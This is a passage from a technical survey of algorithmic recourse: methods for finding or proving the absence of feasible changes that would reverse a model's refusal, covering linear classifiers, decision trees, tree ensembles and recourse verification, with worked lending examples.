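This is a small integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Real models have too many combinations of changes to check one by one, so Ustun and colleagues write the problem in a form that standard software can solve. They list the possible changes to each actionable feature, including no change, and give each one a switch that is either on or off. One constraint requires exactly one switch per feature to be on. Another requires the points gained to cover the shortfall. The software splits the combinations into groups, calculates the best result each group could contain, and discards groups that cannot improve on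 the best answer found so far. It returns either a lowest-cost action or a proof that none exists. In the paper's experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

For a continuous feature such as a payment amount, the list can contain only some of the possible values. This does not affect whether a person has recourse as long as the list includes both ends of the range, because the highest reachable score is always at one of the ends. A coarse list can overstate the cost of recourse, but the gaps between the listed values limit the error. Using a list lets the analyst assign any cost to each change, because the program only looks the costs up. A version of the program without lists works only when cost rises in proportion to the size of the change.

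*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) places this program in a family of methods that guarantee the best solution but often become very slow on large datasets or deep models. The program was not among the 27 methods tested, but the results show why a guarantee is useful even for a linear model. For 50 people whom a linear model predicted would reoffend, most methods found changes that reversed all 50 predictions, but three others reversed only 58%, 38% and 10% of them. The comparison is rough because the methods do not all enforce the same limits. Still, someone using only one of the weaker methods might have concluded that many of these people had no recourse.

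Linear models also allow exact answers to some harder problems. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025) describes a method for finding the best advice when the model may later change by a limited amount. The method is guaranteed to find the best advice for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. For other models, it uses a linear approximation that is accurate near the person's current features. Ustun and colleagues also considered this kind of approximation, but warned that it could not be used to prove that a person has no recourse.

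### Measuring cost in percentiles

Counting steps treats a rise of one income band as equal to repaying one debt. Measuring ordinary distance is no better, since the answer changes if an analyst records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. Ustun and colleagues instead measure how far a person would move relative to other people. Let Qⱼ(v) be the share of the population whose value for feature *j* is *v* or lower. For audits, they use the largest shift in any one feature:

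**cost = the largest value of |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)| over all actionable features**

An action that moves someone from the 50th to the 70th percentile of income and from the 60th to the 30th percentile of debt has a cost of 0.30, the larger of the two shifts. If the lowest-cost action that would get a person approved has a cost of 0.25, that person must move at least 25 percentiles on some feature. After one audit with loose limits, an analyst can see how much a finding of recourse depends on drastic changes by counting the people who would have to move more than 50 percentiles, or more than 90.

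One weakness of the measure is that it counts only the largest shift, so moving 30 percentiles on one feature scores the same as moving 30 on each of five. It can also understate how hard it is to change a yes-or-no feature. If only 5% of people have a savings account, opening one counts as a shift of just 5 percentiles, although accounts may be rare because they are hard to get. Unless an expert adjusts the measure, it also assumes that a percentile of income is as hard to gain as a percentile of any other feature.

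When the aim is to advise one person, Ustun and colleagues use a cost that adds up the changes and rises steeply near the top of the range. It depends on the share of people who rank above the person on each feature. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile cuts that share in half, from 10% to 5%, and costs log(10/5), or about 0.69. Going from the 50th to the 55th cuts it only from 50% to 45% and costs log(50/45), or about 0.11. (The paper prints these fractions the other way up, which would give every increase a negative cost.)

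### Flipsets

The action rated easiest may not suit the person who receives it, so Ustun and colleagues produce a "flipset", a list of alternative changes that would each reverse the refusal. They solve the integer program, record the answer, and add a constraint that forbids changing exactly the same combination of features again. They repeat this until the list is long enough or no solutions remain. Each entry is the action rated easiest for its combination of features.

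At the first lender, where Ben needed three points, his full flipset has four entries. He can change savings and debts, savings and income, income and debts, or all three. The last entry is redundant, because changing two is enough for approval. At the third lender, Ana's flipset has only one entry, because every action that works for her changes the same three features. She has two equally easy ways to change them, but the list shows only one, because a flipset includes only one action for each set of features.

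For one person refused by a model trained on credit card data, the options included raising their latest payment from $0 to $790, or raising it to $515 and increasing the number of months with a zero balance in the last six from one to two.

The program follows the model's weights even when they make little sense. In another experiment, one of the options for a 28-year-old borrower included making one more payment 60 to 89 days late. The fitted model gave such payments a positive weight, so another one would have raised the borrower's score. The action set allowed it because the researchers had let the number of late payments go up or down. The option described the model correctly, but no lender should send it to a customer.

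Lenders may not want to send flipsets because people could combine enough of them to reconstruct a confidential model. Ustun and colleagues note this risk and point to a German campaign that tried to reverse-engineer the Schufa credit score with data from volunteers.

### Two experiments from 2019

Ustun and colleagues used these tools to test whether ordinary choices in building a model affect recourse. One experiment, the credit card audit, treated a predicted default on the next payment as a refusal. People could raise their education level and change their spending and payment patterns, but their age, marital status and past overdue payments were fixed.

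The researchers trained nine logistic regression models that differed only in the strength of an ℓ1 penalty. This common type of penalty grows with the total size of a model's weights, which pushes the less useful weights to zero and leaves a simpler model. The strength of the penalty had little effect on the error rate but a large effect on recourse. Everyone had recourse under weak penalties, but fewer people did under stronger ones because the penalty removed actionable features from the model. Each removal reduced the points people could gain, while those who had once defaulted still lost points for having done so.

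The median cost of recourse also rose, from 0.20 to 0.39. With the strongest penalties, the typical person who still had recourse had to move at least 39 percentiles on some feature. That figure leaves out everyone who had lost recourse, so it understates the harm. Ustun and colleagues argued that a developer who compared these models only on accuracy could choose one that left some people without recourse, even though another was almost as accurate and gave everyone recourse. They did not claim that ℓ1 penalties reduce recourse in general.

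The other experiment was about groups missing from the training data. Young adults often have too little credit history to get loans, so lenders have few records of how they repay. To imitate this, the researchers used the Give Me Some Credit dataset of 150,000 people. They trained one model on 112,500 of them and another on the same group without the 14,380 who were under 35. They set each model's threshold to approve 10% of people, and assumed that people could change every feature except their age and number of dependents.

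For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the model trained on everyone and 0.66 under the model trained on data that included no one their age. The difference was smaller for older people.

The published weights suggest why. Leaving out young people raised the weight on each year of age from 0.038 to 0.049, so being young lowered a person's score more. It also reduced the weights on most features that people could change, so most improvements raised the score less. For example, avoiding one payment 30 to 59 days late added 0.34 points instead of 0.51.

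The problem would not have shown up in accuracy figures. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks people by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the model trained without young adults scored 0.710 and the other 0.693. Each model was tested on the kind of people it had been trained on, so the test of the first one included nobody under 35. The experiment probably underestimated the difficulty of recourse for both models, because it let people undo late payments that had already happened.

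## Recourse in decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "two or more open debts?", and the result of each test determines which comes next. Every series of results ends at a leaf, which holds a decision. One test on a past default can therefore settle the outcome, however much an applicant improves on everything else. In a linear classifier, by contrast, a large enough gain on one feature can make up for a loss on another.

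### One box per leaf

The tests on the path to a leaf set a range of values for each feature. These ranges form a box, and every possible applicant falls into exactly one leaf's box. An analyst can find out whether a refused person has recourse by deleting every leaf whose conditions that person can never meet, then checking whether any approving leaf remains.

Two invented trees each refuse Ana and Ben, who both have two debts and no savings account. The default-first tree refuses anyone who has ever defaulted and approves everyone else with a savings account or at most one debt. The debts-first tree refuses anyone with two or more debts and approves everyone else who has a savings account or has never defaulted.

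| Tree | Leaf | Decision | Can Ben reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-first | Has defaulted | Refuse | Yes (he is there now) |
| Default-first | Never defaulted, savings account | Approve | No |
| Default-first | Never defaulted, no savings account, 0 or 1 debts | Approve | No |
| Default-first | Never defaulted, no savings account, 2 or more debts | Refuse | No |
| Debts-first | 2 or more debts | Refuse | Yes (he is there now) |
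| Debts-first | 0 or 1 debts, savings account | Approve | Yes |
| Debts-first | 0 or 1 debts, no savings account, never defaulted | Approve | No |
| Debts-first | 0 or 1 debts, no savings account, has defaulted | Refuse | Yes |

All 50 profiles in Ben's reachable set fall into a single leaf of the default-first tree, where the prediction is refusal. The debts-first tree uses the same three features but tests for a default only among people with few debts and no savings account. Ben can avoid that test by repaying one debt and opening an account. Ana can get approved under either tree by repaying one debt. Whether someone has recourse therefore depends on where a tree tests an immutable feature, as well as on whether it does.

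The list of leaves also gives the cheapest action. If a leaf accepts values of feature *j* from lⱼ to uⱼ, the smallest change that brings a person into that range is:

**aⱼ = median(xⱼ, lⱼ, uⱼ) − xⱼ**

The median of the three numbers is the person's value if it is already in range, and the nearer end of the range otherwise. For Ben's surviving leaf, the change in debts is median(2, 0, 1) − 2 = −1. The analyst calculates the cost of reaching each surviving leaf this way and picks the leaf with the lowest cost.

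When constraints link features, as with Clara's age and account history, a person may be able to meet each of a leaf's conditions separately but never all of them at once. The analyst therefore has to check all of a leaf's conditions together.

Searching a single tree is quick because, as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) note in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, a tree rarely has more than several hundred leaves to check. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) proves that fast algorithms exist for finding which changes would alter a tree's prediction, but that the same problems are intractable for decision lists and decision sets. These are plain collections of if-then rules and are also readable, so readability alone does not explain why the problems are easier for trees.

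### Why combining trees makes recourse hard to find

Tree ensembles, which combine many trees, are among the strongest predictors for data in tables, according to *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026). A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of past applicants and usually predicts by majority vote. Boosted ensembles such as XGBoost build trees one after another to correct earlier errors, then add up the trees' scores.

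Suppose a lender uses a forest of three small trees:

- the low-debt tree approves people with at most one debt
- the high-debt tree approves people with at least three debts
- the no-default tree approves people who have never defaulted

The high-debt tree is odd, but the same feature can have different effects in trees grown from different samples. An applicant gets the loan if at least two trees vote to approve it.

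| | 0 or 1 debts | 2 debts | 3 or 4 debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defaulted | 2 votes: approve | 1 vote: refuse | 2 votes: approve |
| Has defaulted | 1 vote: refuse | 0 votes: refuse | 1 vote: refuse |

Ana already has one vote and can get a second by repaying a debt. Ben can never get the no-default tree's vote, so he needs both of the others. One requires at most one debt and the other requires at least three, so he can get either vote, by repaying a debt or taking on another, but not both. He therefore has no recourse, although he would have it if the lender used either of these two trees alone.

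The table shows that this forest is itself a partition into boxes. The same is true of any tree ensemble, and Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) use this fact in *Counterfactual Maps*. The difficulty is the number of boxes. Three trees with two leaves each give eight combinations of leaves, of which two are contradictory and six appear in the table. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each give more than 10¹⁵⁰ combinations. Many of those are contradictory too, but there are too many to check one by one. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that the smallest change can be found in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, which helps with three trees but not with hundreds.

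In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Tolomei and colleagues (2017) cite a proof for a closely related problem, which Cui, Chen and colleagues (2015) had studied in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees*. The proof uses a puzzle called DNF-MAXSAT, in which the aim is to satisfy as many groups of yes-or-no conditions as possible at once. A group counts only if all its conditions hold. The puzzle can be turned into a forest with one tree per group, where each tree approves only if every condition in its group holds. The number of approving votes is then the number of satisfied groups. Adding trees that always approve or always refuse adjusts how many groups a majority requires. A method that could always tell quickly whether a person can reach a majority would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. This makes it hard to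 decide whether someone has any recourse in a forest, let alone to find the easiest action.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), a review of such results, finds that the search is hard for ensembles and for most single models, with decision trees among the few exceptions. These results concern the worst case, so the search may be much easier for a particular forest.

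### Feature tweaking

Tolomei and colleagues avoided the full search by working on one tree at a time. Their method, feature tweaking, has five steps:

1. Take each tree that votes to refuse, and skip the trees that already vote to approve.
2. List the paths through that tree that end in approval.
3. For each path, change the person's features so that they pass every test on it. A setting called the tolerance determines how far past each threshold a feature moves.
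4. Run the changed record through the whole forest, and keep it only if the forest approves.
5. Return the kept record with the lowest cost.

The fourth step is needed because a change that gains one tree's vote can lose another's. Ana can gain the low-debt tree's vote by repaying a debt. The forest then classifies her as approved, so the method keeps the change. For Ben, repaying a debt and taking on another debt each produce only one vote, and the path through the no-default tree would require erasing his default. The method therefore returns nothing, which is correct in this case.

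If a tree that approves anyone with a savings account replaces the high-debt tree, Ben can get the loan by repaying one debt and opening an account, which together give him two votes. Feature tweaking misses this because each change it tries comes from a path through a single tree. It tries the two changes separately, discards each because it gives Ben only one vote, and again returns nothing. Because it returns nothing for both forests, its output cannot show whether Ben has recourse.

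The original experiment shows a similar problem. Tolomei and colleagues applied their method to a forest of 1,000 trees that predicted the quality of online adverts. The method found a change for 58.5% of low-quality adverts with a tolerance of 0.01 standard deviations, 77.4% with a tolerance of 0.5, and 63.2% with a tolerance of 1. Only the tolerance differed, so at 0.01 the method must have missed a change for at least 18.9% of these adverts. The adverts that never received a recommendation may have had fixed predictions, since the forest relied heavily on historical features that advertisers could not alter. The search may also have missed a change for them.

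Khouna, Ferry and Vidal later measured how often this happens by comparing such methods with exact ones. They trained forests of 100 trees, each up to five levels deep, and searched for counterfactuals for 1,000 cases per dataset. Exact methods found one every time. Feature tweaking failed in 41% of cases on reoffending records, 63% on credit-risk records from the scoring company FICO, and 93% on breast cancer records. DiCE, which samples possible changes without using the structure of the trees, failed in 1% to 17% of cases.

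When feature tweaking does find a change, the change may be much larger than necessary. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) compared feature tweaking with an exact method on eight datasets. Its changes were 1.4 to 31.7 times as large as the smallest possible on six datasets, and it found none on the other two. These ratios vary with the software and the way researchers prepare the data. On two versions of the same reoffending records, Parmentier and Vidal found that feature tweaking's changes were 4.5 times as large as necessary, while Khouna, Ferry and Vidal found that its successful changes were close to the smallest possible.

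The method of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada searches only boxes that contain past applicants. In the comparison by Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, it always found a counterfactual, though on average its changes were up to 3.4 times as large as necessary. But if a person's frozen features rule out every approving box that contains a past applicant, the method finds nothing, even if the person could reach an empty approving box.

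### Exact search

An exact method considers all the trees together, so it can combine changes suggested by different trees, and it can prove that no combination works. Parmentier and Vidal use mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value in a range. This extends the kind of program that found Ana's easiest action under a linear model. Khouna, Emine and colleagues instead use constraint programming, in which software keeps a list of possible values for each variable and removes those that cannot be part of a solution.

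| What the program must represent | Parmentier and Vidal: mixed-integer programming | Khouna, Emine and colleagues: constraint programming |
|---|---|---|
| The leaf a person reaches in each tree | A left-or-right switch for each level of the tree | A switch for each leaf, with exactly one on per tree |
| Numerical features | A value tied to the trees' thresholds by inequalities | The interval between two thresholds that contains the value |
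| Votes | A weighted sum in which approval must beat refusal | The same sum, with fractional scores converted to whole numbers |
| Frozen features | New value = old value | New value = old value |

Parmentier and Vidal's program stays small because it uses only one binary variable for each level of tests in a tree. A tree with five levels and 32 leaves needs five such variables, whereas earlier exact programs used one for each leaf and others for the possible values of each feature. Both methods can also let a feature change in only one direction, or make one change depend on another.

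Every tree must use the same feature values, a requirement that a tree-by-tree search checks only at the end. Ben's first forest shows how constraint programming uses it. The trees' thresholds divide the number of debts into three intervals: 0 to 1, 2, and 3 to 4. All the values in an interval lead to the same leaf in every tree, so the software can treat them as one value. It fixes Ben's default at 1, which rules out the approving leaf of the no-default tree, so he needs the approving leaves of both other trees. The low-debt tree's approving leaf requires 0 to 1 debts, and the high-debt tree's requires 3 to 4. No interval satisfies both, which proves that Ben has no recourse. If the savings tree replaces the high-debt tree, there is no contradiction, and the software finds the action that feature tweaking missed.

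This kind of proof requires the search to finish. If the software runs out of time without finding an action, one may still exist, just as when feature tweaking fails to find one. Parmentier and Vidal's program took between half a second and three seconds on average for forests of 100 trees with five levels. For the hardest case they describe, a forest of 500 trees, it finished within two minutes, while two older exact methods ran for more than five hours without finishing.

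Khouna, Emine and colleagues compared four exact methods on ten datasets. They used forests in which each tree casts one vote, forests in which each tree contributes a fractional score, and XGBoost ensembles. For each type they ran 2,500 searches on ensembles of 100 trees, with a limit of 15 minutes per search. The fastest method depended on the type of ensemble:

- For forests with one vote per tree, the fastest was MaxSAT, which writes the whole problem as true-or-false statements and charges a cost for each change to the person's features.
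- For fractional scores and XGBoost, constraint programming was fastest. With fractional scores, its median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the datasets, against 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for mixed-integer programming.
- A fourth method, which solves a sequence of logical problems, was much slower and could not handle XGBoost.

Much of constraint programming's speed advantage over mixed-integer programming came from faster setup of each problem. Once the problems were set up, the two methods solved them at about the same speed.

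This comparison froze no features, which is an important gap for recourse. Anyone refused could copy an approved profile, so the experiments measured how fast each method finds the smallest change, but not how fast it can prove that someone like Ben has no recourse. Parmentier and Vidal did hold sex fixed and prevent age from decreasing where the data included them, but they left other features free.

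The smallest change may also lead to a very unusual profile. A forest assigns a decision to every box, including those with few or no past applicants, and an exact search will use such a box if it is close. Parmentier and Vidal checked for this with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that identifies unusual records. For 20 people predicted to default on their credit cards, none of the smallest changes led to a plausible profile. When they required plausible profiles, the program still found a change for everyone, but the average size of the change rose from 0.03 to 0.56. How often the smallest change is implausible evidently depends on the set-up. Khouna, Emine and colleagues used a revised test and searched for changes in both directions between approval and refusal, and they found that 70% of the smallest changes in the same data were plausible.

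An organisation that needs answers for many people can do most of the computation in advance. The method of Khouna, Ferry and Vidal converts a forest into its boxes once, then looks up the nearest approving box for each person. On the FICO records, preparing the boxes and finding 1,000 counterfactuals took less than 20 seconds, against about 21 minutes for mixed-integer programming. Preparation alone took over nine minutes on the breast cancer data, and it remains the main obstacle for larger forests. The method can handle frozen features by removing boxes or by adding a large penalty for forbidden changes. If the penalty is large enough and the nearest box still requires a forbidden change, the person has no recourse.

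Both programs need access to the trees themselves. Checking every point in a person's reachable set works for any model but is practical only when that set is small.

### Growing trees that preserve recourse

Exact search can show that Ben has no recourse, but giving him recourse requires a different model. The default-first and debts-first trees use the same features, so a developer who finds two such trees about equally accurate could choose the one that leaves more people a way to get approved. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) builds this preference into training. Methods that train other kinds of model to preserve recourse adjust the model in small steps, which does not work for a tree's abrupt splits.

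The method starts from a quantity called recourse risk:

**recourse risk = the share of people who have no permitted action that costs at most ε and leads to approval**

People the tree already approves count as having recourse, since doing nothing is a permitted action. An action's cost is the largest percentile shift it makes in any feature, as in the audits of Ustun and colleagues. The main experiments set ε at 0.3, or 30 percentiles.

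An ordinary algorithm grows a tree by trying every available test at a leaf and choosing the one that best separates people who repaid from people who defaulted. Kanamori and colleagues instead choose the test, and the decisions for the two new leaves, with the lowest value of:

**error rate + λ × recourse risk**

The developer sets λ, the weight on recourse. Suppose a test on past defaults would misclassify 10% of people and leave 40% without manageable recourse, while a test on debts would misclassify 20% and leave nobody without it. With λ at 0, the algorithm picks the test on defaults, which has the lower error rate. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, so it picks the test on debts. The extra term does not change how training time grows with the amount of data, because the measure of difficulty lets the algorithm check each feature separately when determining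 whether a person can reach a leaf.

If the finished tree still leaves too many people without recourse, a second step changes some leaves from refusal to approval. Each change usually adds errors, because most past applicants at a refusing leaf did not repay, but it also gives recourse to everyone who can reach that leaf at an acceptable cost. The algorithm repeatedly picks the leaf that gives recourse to the most additional people per additional error, until the share of people without recourse falls to a chosen limit.

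Some trees become much less accurate when they are relabelled this way to provide recourse. In the default-first tree, the only way to give Ben recourse is to approve the whole leaf of people who have defaulted. Kanamori and colleagues saw a similar effect in two of their four datasets, where relabelling significantly reduced the accuracy of trees grown without regard to recourse. Relabelling worked better when they had already taken recourse into account while growing the tree.

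The paper gives a statistical bound on the share of new applicants without recourse. With 10,000 people in the sample and ten refusing leaves that the algorithm could relabel, that share should exceed the share in the sample by at most about 2.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 such leaves, the margin grows to almost 19 points. Strictly, the bound holds only if the sample was not used to grow the tree, because the calculation treats the tree's tests as fixed.

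Kanamori and colleagues build a forest by growing each tree with the new criterion and letting the trees vote. The relabelling guarantee does not carry over, since a forest can leave someone without recourse even if several of its trees offer it, as in Ben's case. The experiments therefore matter more for forests than for single trees. Kanamori and colleagues compared forests of 200 trees grown in the ordinary way, from changeable features only, and with the new criterion. The table shows how often an exact solver, limited to 60 seconds per person, produced a valid action for people the forest refused.

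| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Changeable features only | Recourse-aware forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 23.4% | 13.2% | 89.6% |
| Credit card default | 70.4% | Nobody refused | 97.6% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 74.8% | 79.0% | 93.8% |
| Reoffending (Bail) | 7.6% | 25.0% | 72.4% |

Kanamori and colleagues describe the recourse-aware models' accuracy as comparable to that of the alternatives on almost all the datasets, but they show it in charts without exact numbers. Raising λ generally increased recourse and reduced predictive performance. They chose λ for each dataset after plotting accuracy against recourse, which may make the results look somewhat better than a developer could expect on new data. The recourse-aware models also made actions easier, and for FICO the average cost of an action fell from 0.43 under the ordinary forest to 0.22 under the recourse-aware one.

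Dropping every feature that people cannot change can make a model useless. The credit card model that used only changeable features lacked facts such as past overdue payments, and it predicted that everyone would repay. Nobody lacked recourse, but the model identified no one who would default.

The table gives the percentage of refused people for whom the solver found a valid action, which can be lower than the percentage who have recourse. In the FICO experiment, people could move every changeable feature to any value in its range, so a forest that used only those features gave everyone recourse. Yet the solver found a valid action for only 13.2%. The time limit or the cost limit must explain the rest. The figures are better evidence that recourse became less costly and easier to find than that people without recourse gained it.

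The action sets also allowed some unrealistic changes. For the COMPAS data, the researchers froze race and gender but let a person's number of prior offences fall. For FICO, they let people change the record of their worst ever delinquency, even though that delinquency, like Ben's default, has already happened.

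## Refusals that no permitted change can reverse

A refusal is fixed if the model gives the same output at every point in the person's reachable set. A failed search, like those in the forest experiments of Kanamori and colleagues, does not show that a refusal is fixed, because the search may have missed a change that would reverse it. A lender can correct a missed change by searching better, but if no such change exists, only a different model will help.

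Kothari and colleagues call checking whether any permitted change can reverse a refusal "recourse verification", and they separate it from finding good advice. In their scheme, a method may return "yes" if it has an action that works and "no" if it has a proof that none does. Otherwise it must abstain.

### An accurate model that leaves 42 people without recourse

Kothari and colleagues illustrate the problem with 150 invented borrowers and two features: whether someone has applied before, and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes but never back.

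| Applied before | Aged 60 or over | Defaulted | Repaid | Most accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 25 | Will repay |
| No | Yes | 11 | 25 | Will repay |
| Yes | No | 12 | 25 | Will repay |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 15 | Will default |

The most accurate classifier that uses only these features predicts the majority outcome in each row, and it is wrong about 10 + 11 + 12 + 15 = 48 people. It refuses all 42 people in the last row, including the 15 who repaid. They cannot become younger or undo an earlier application, so their reachable set contains only their current point and their predictions are fixed.

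The only way to give these people recourse is to approve all of them. That would correct 15 errors but add 27, and lower accuracy from 68% to 60%. The model also penalises reapplying, because it refuses a 62-year-old on a second application but would approve the same person on a first.

### Listing every reachable point

Kothari and colleagues verify recourse by listing a person's whole reachable set before querying the model. Starting from the person's current features, they solve an integer program for the smallest permitted action other than doing nothing. They record the resulting point, add a constraint that excludes this action, and solve the program again, repeating until no action remains and the list is complete.

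The number of points multiplies with each extra feature, so the method splits the features into groups with no constraints between them. Ben's income, savings and debts can change independently. Listing five income bands, two savings values and five debt values takes 12 entries, and combining them gives all 50 points. With 20 independent yes-or-no features, 40 entries represent more than a million points. The model may still have to classify many of those combinations, but each one doesn't require solving a separate optimisation problem.

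The last step is to run the model on the listed points until it approves one. If it refuses them all, no permitted change can reverse the refusal. This step requires only the model's predictions, so the lender can keep the same list when it retrains or replaces the model. It can also reuse most of the work of making a list for people who differ only in an immutable feature, such as place of birth. One approved point proves that a person has recourse, so an auditor can start with short lists and complete only those with no approved point.

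Sometimes a model's error rate alone is enough to show that a person has recourse. Suppose 1,000 people in a dataset repaid their loans, and 50 of them have profiles that Ben could reach. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 50 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those profiles, so Ben has recourse. This shortcut requires data with enough repaid loans inside each person's reachable set.

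Continuous features are the main limit of the method. No list can contain every possible income, and a forest might approve only a narrow range that falls between two listed values. Kothari and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by dividing continuous features into bands. They suggest that sampling could extend the method, but if none of the sampled changes led to approval, that would show only that recourse is unlikely. They can still check whether a particular change is permitted when features are continuous, which catches bad advice but cannot prove that no good advice exists. The method also assumes that each action has a known effect on other features.

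### How common fixed refusals are

Kothari and colleagues trained three types of model on each of three lending datasets. HELOC, which contains FICO credit-risk records, covers 5,842 applicants for home-equity credit, German Credit covers 1,000 people, and their version of Give Me Some Credit covers 120,268. The table shows the share of refused people who had no recourse.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
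|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The true shares could be higher, because real applicants face further limits of their own. For German Credit they could also be lower, because the action set keeps the loan amount fixed, and some of the people counted might have obtained a smaller loan if they had asked.

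On HELOC, the forest and the XGBoost model ranked applicants almost equally well. They scored 0.785 and 0.788 on the measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A lender that chose XGBoost would leave a smaller share of refused applicants without recourse, by nine percentage points, and lose no accuracy. (Kothari and colleagues give the gap as 11% in their text, but their table of results shows nine points.)

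The forest had the opposite effect on Give Me Some Credit, where it left almost nobody without recourse but ranked people much worse, at 0.793 against 0.844. On German Credit it ranked people slightly better than XGBoost but left four times the share without recourse. No model type was best throughout, so a developer has to measure recourse for each candidate. Kothari and colleagues propose doing this during training, while the developer is still choosing a model's settings. Small adjustments may be enough, because a model can give someone recourse by approving a point they can reach, even if it still refuses them as they are now.

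A fixed refusal can also hide the model's mistakes. Lenders usually have to lend to people to learn whether they repay, so someone who can never get approved never produces the record that would show the refusal was wrong.

### Impossible advice and missed advice

Kothari and colleagues used their lists to check the advice from two methods, DiCE and the 2019 integer program of Ustun and colleagues. They counted loopholes, where the advice breaks a constraint and so the person cannot follow it, and blindspots, where the method fails to find any action for someone who has recourse. The figures are shares of all the people each model refused, and the ranges for DiCE cover the three types of model.

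| Method | Failure | HELOC | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program (logistic regression only) | Loopholes | 41.1% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Integer program (logistic regression only) | Blindspots | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| DiCE | Loopholes | 29.5–42.1% | 16.6–24.0% | 34.6–57.7% |
| DiCE | Blindspots | 19.8–21.1% | 0.0–3.4% | 2.3–5.0% |

The integer program's loopholes arose because, in this comparison, it enforced limits on single features but not links between them. On HELOC, it therefore gave advice to about 8% of the people refused, although they had no recourse. It recommended something impossible to another 33%, who did have recourse.

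An exact method should have no blindspots if its action set is correct. The 1.3% blindspot rate on German Credit probably arose because the program held age constant. The full action set lets age rise along with years at an address, and some people may have needed to get older to be approved.

DiCE found no recourse for 42.7% of the people whom XGBoost refused on HELOC, although roughly half of them had some. DiCE returned the same error message for everyone in this group, which suggested trying different parameters, but no parameters would have worked for those without recourse.

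Kothari and colleagues consider loopholes more harmful than blindspots because an analyst can see when a method returns nothing but gets no warning of a loophole. A basic check does not catch every loophole. About 27% of people in the same test received advice to change five or more features at once, and spotting a conflict among that many changes usually takes software. Blindspots can also do harm if a lender assumes that no recourse exists because the method found none, and tells the applicant so.

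Simple constraints can make recourse look almost universal. When the integer program's constraints specified only which HELOC features were frozen and which values were valid, it produced an action for 99.9% of the people whom logistic regression refused. For 95.5% of those refused, the action broke a rule in the full set of constraints. Adding one-way limits, such as an average account age that can only rise, reduced the share given an action to the 85.9% mentioned earlier, although only 77.8% actually had recourse. (In their main text, Kothari and colleagues say that recourse appeared feasible for about 99% even with one-way limits, which does not match their detailed results.) One-way limits are easy to write down, and adding them was enough to identify almost two-thirds of the fixed predictions.

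### Proving that a whole group has no recourse

Checking people one at a time covers only those whose records the auditor holds. Everyone in the training data might have recourse while a future applicant is still refused permanently. Lawless and colleagues therefore test whole regions of possible applicants. They call a region confined if everyone in it has a fixed prediction, and responsive if everyone in it has recourse. Many regions are neither. ReVer, their method for linear classifiers, searches for the largest confined box, such as "aged 21 to 25, any income".

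Proving that a box is confined means showing that no person in it has any action that works, which could require checking billions of combinations. ReVer avoids this by using Farkas' lemma, a 1902 result about linear inequalities. According to the lemma, either some set of values satisfies all the inequalities, or a weighted sum of them produces an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1. The weights certify that no solution exists, and anyone can check them by computing the sum.

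The third lender, which starts everybody at −5 points, provides an example. Someone who has ever defaulted gets approved only if:

**income band + 2 · savings − debts ≥ 8**

The lender's table also sets three limits: the income band is at most 4, savings is at most 1, and debts are at least 0. Counting the savings limit twice and the others once gives:

**income band + 2 · savings − debts ≤ 4 + 2 − 0 = 6**

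The same quantity cannot be both at least 8 and at most 6, so these weights prove the earlier finding that nobody who has defaulted can get approved. ReVer searches for the weights and the edges of the box together, and makes the box as large as it can.

The lemma applies only to variables that can take fractional values. This is a problem when half a change would be enough but only whole changes are possible, as with opening a savings account. Lawless and colleagues prove that the problem cannot arise under many common constraints. For the others, they fix the features that cause it at each possible value and find a certificate for each case. Fixing all 42 yes-or-no features in HELOC would give more than four trillion cases, but they needed only four cases.

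ReVer was tested on logistic regression models for the HELOC and Give Me Some Credit datasets and for a set of Twitter accounts used to detect bots. Members of each group shared the same immutable features, such as age and number of dependents, and ReVer was compared with an audit of the training records in each group.

| | HELOC | Give Me Some Credit | Twitter accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups tested | 155 | 715 | 20 |
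| Everyone has recourse | 54.2% | 60.1% | 25.0% |
| Nobody has recourse | 0.0% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Training records wrongly suggest that everyone has recourse | 37.4% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Training records wrongly suggest that nobody has recourse | 0.6% | 1.1% | 20.0% |

Many of the people whom the training records missed were hypothetical. In the half of the data they had held back, Lawless and colleagues found real people with fixed predictions in some groups that had been, or would have been, wrongly cleared based on the training records. These groups made up only 1.9% of all groups for HELOC, 3.1% for Give Me Some Credit and 15% for the Twitter accounts. A model in use would be applied to far more people than these test sets contain, so more of the missed cases would turn up. The errors also became more common when the training data over-represented people likely to get the desired result.

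ReVer took less than five seconds per group on average, but it may produce too many descriptions to read. Lawless and colleagues stopped searching each dataset after finding 100 confined boxes.

### Pennsylvania's sentencing risk instrument

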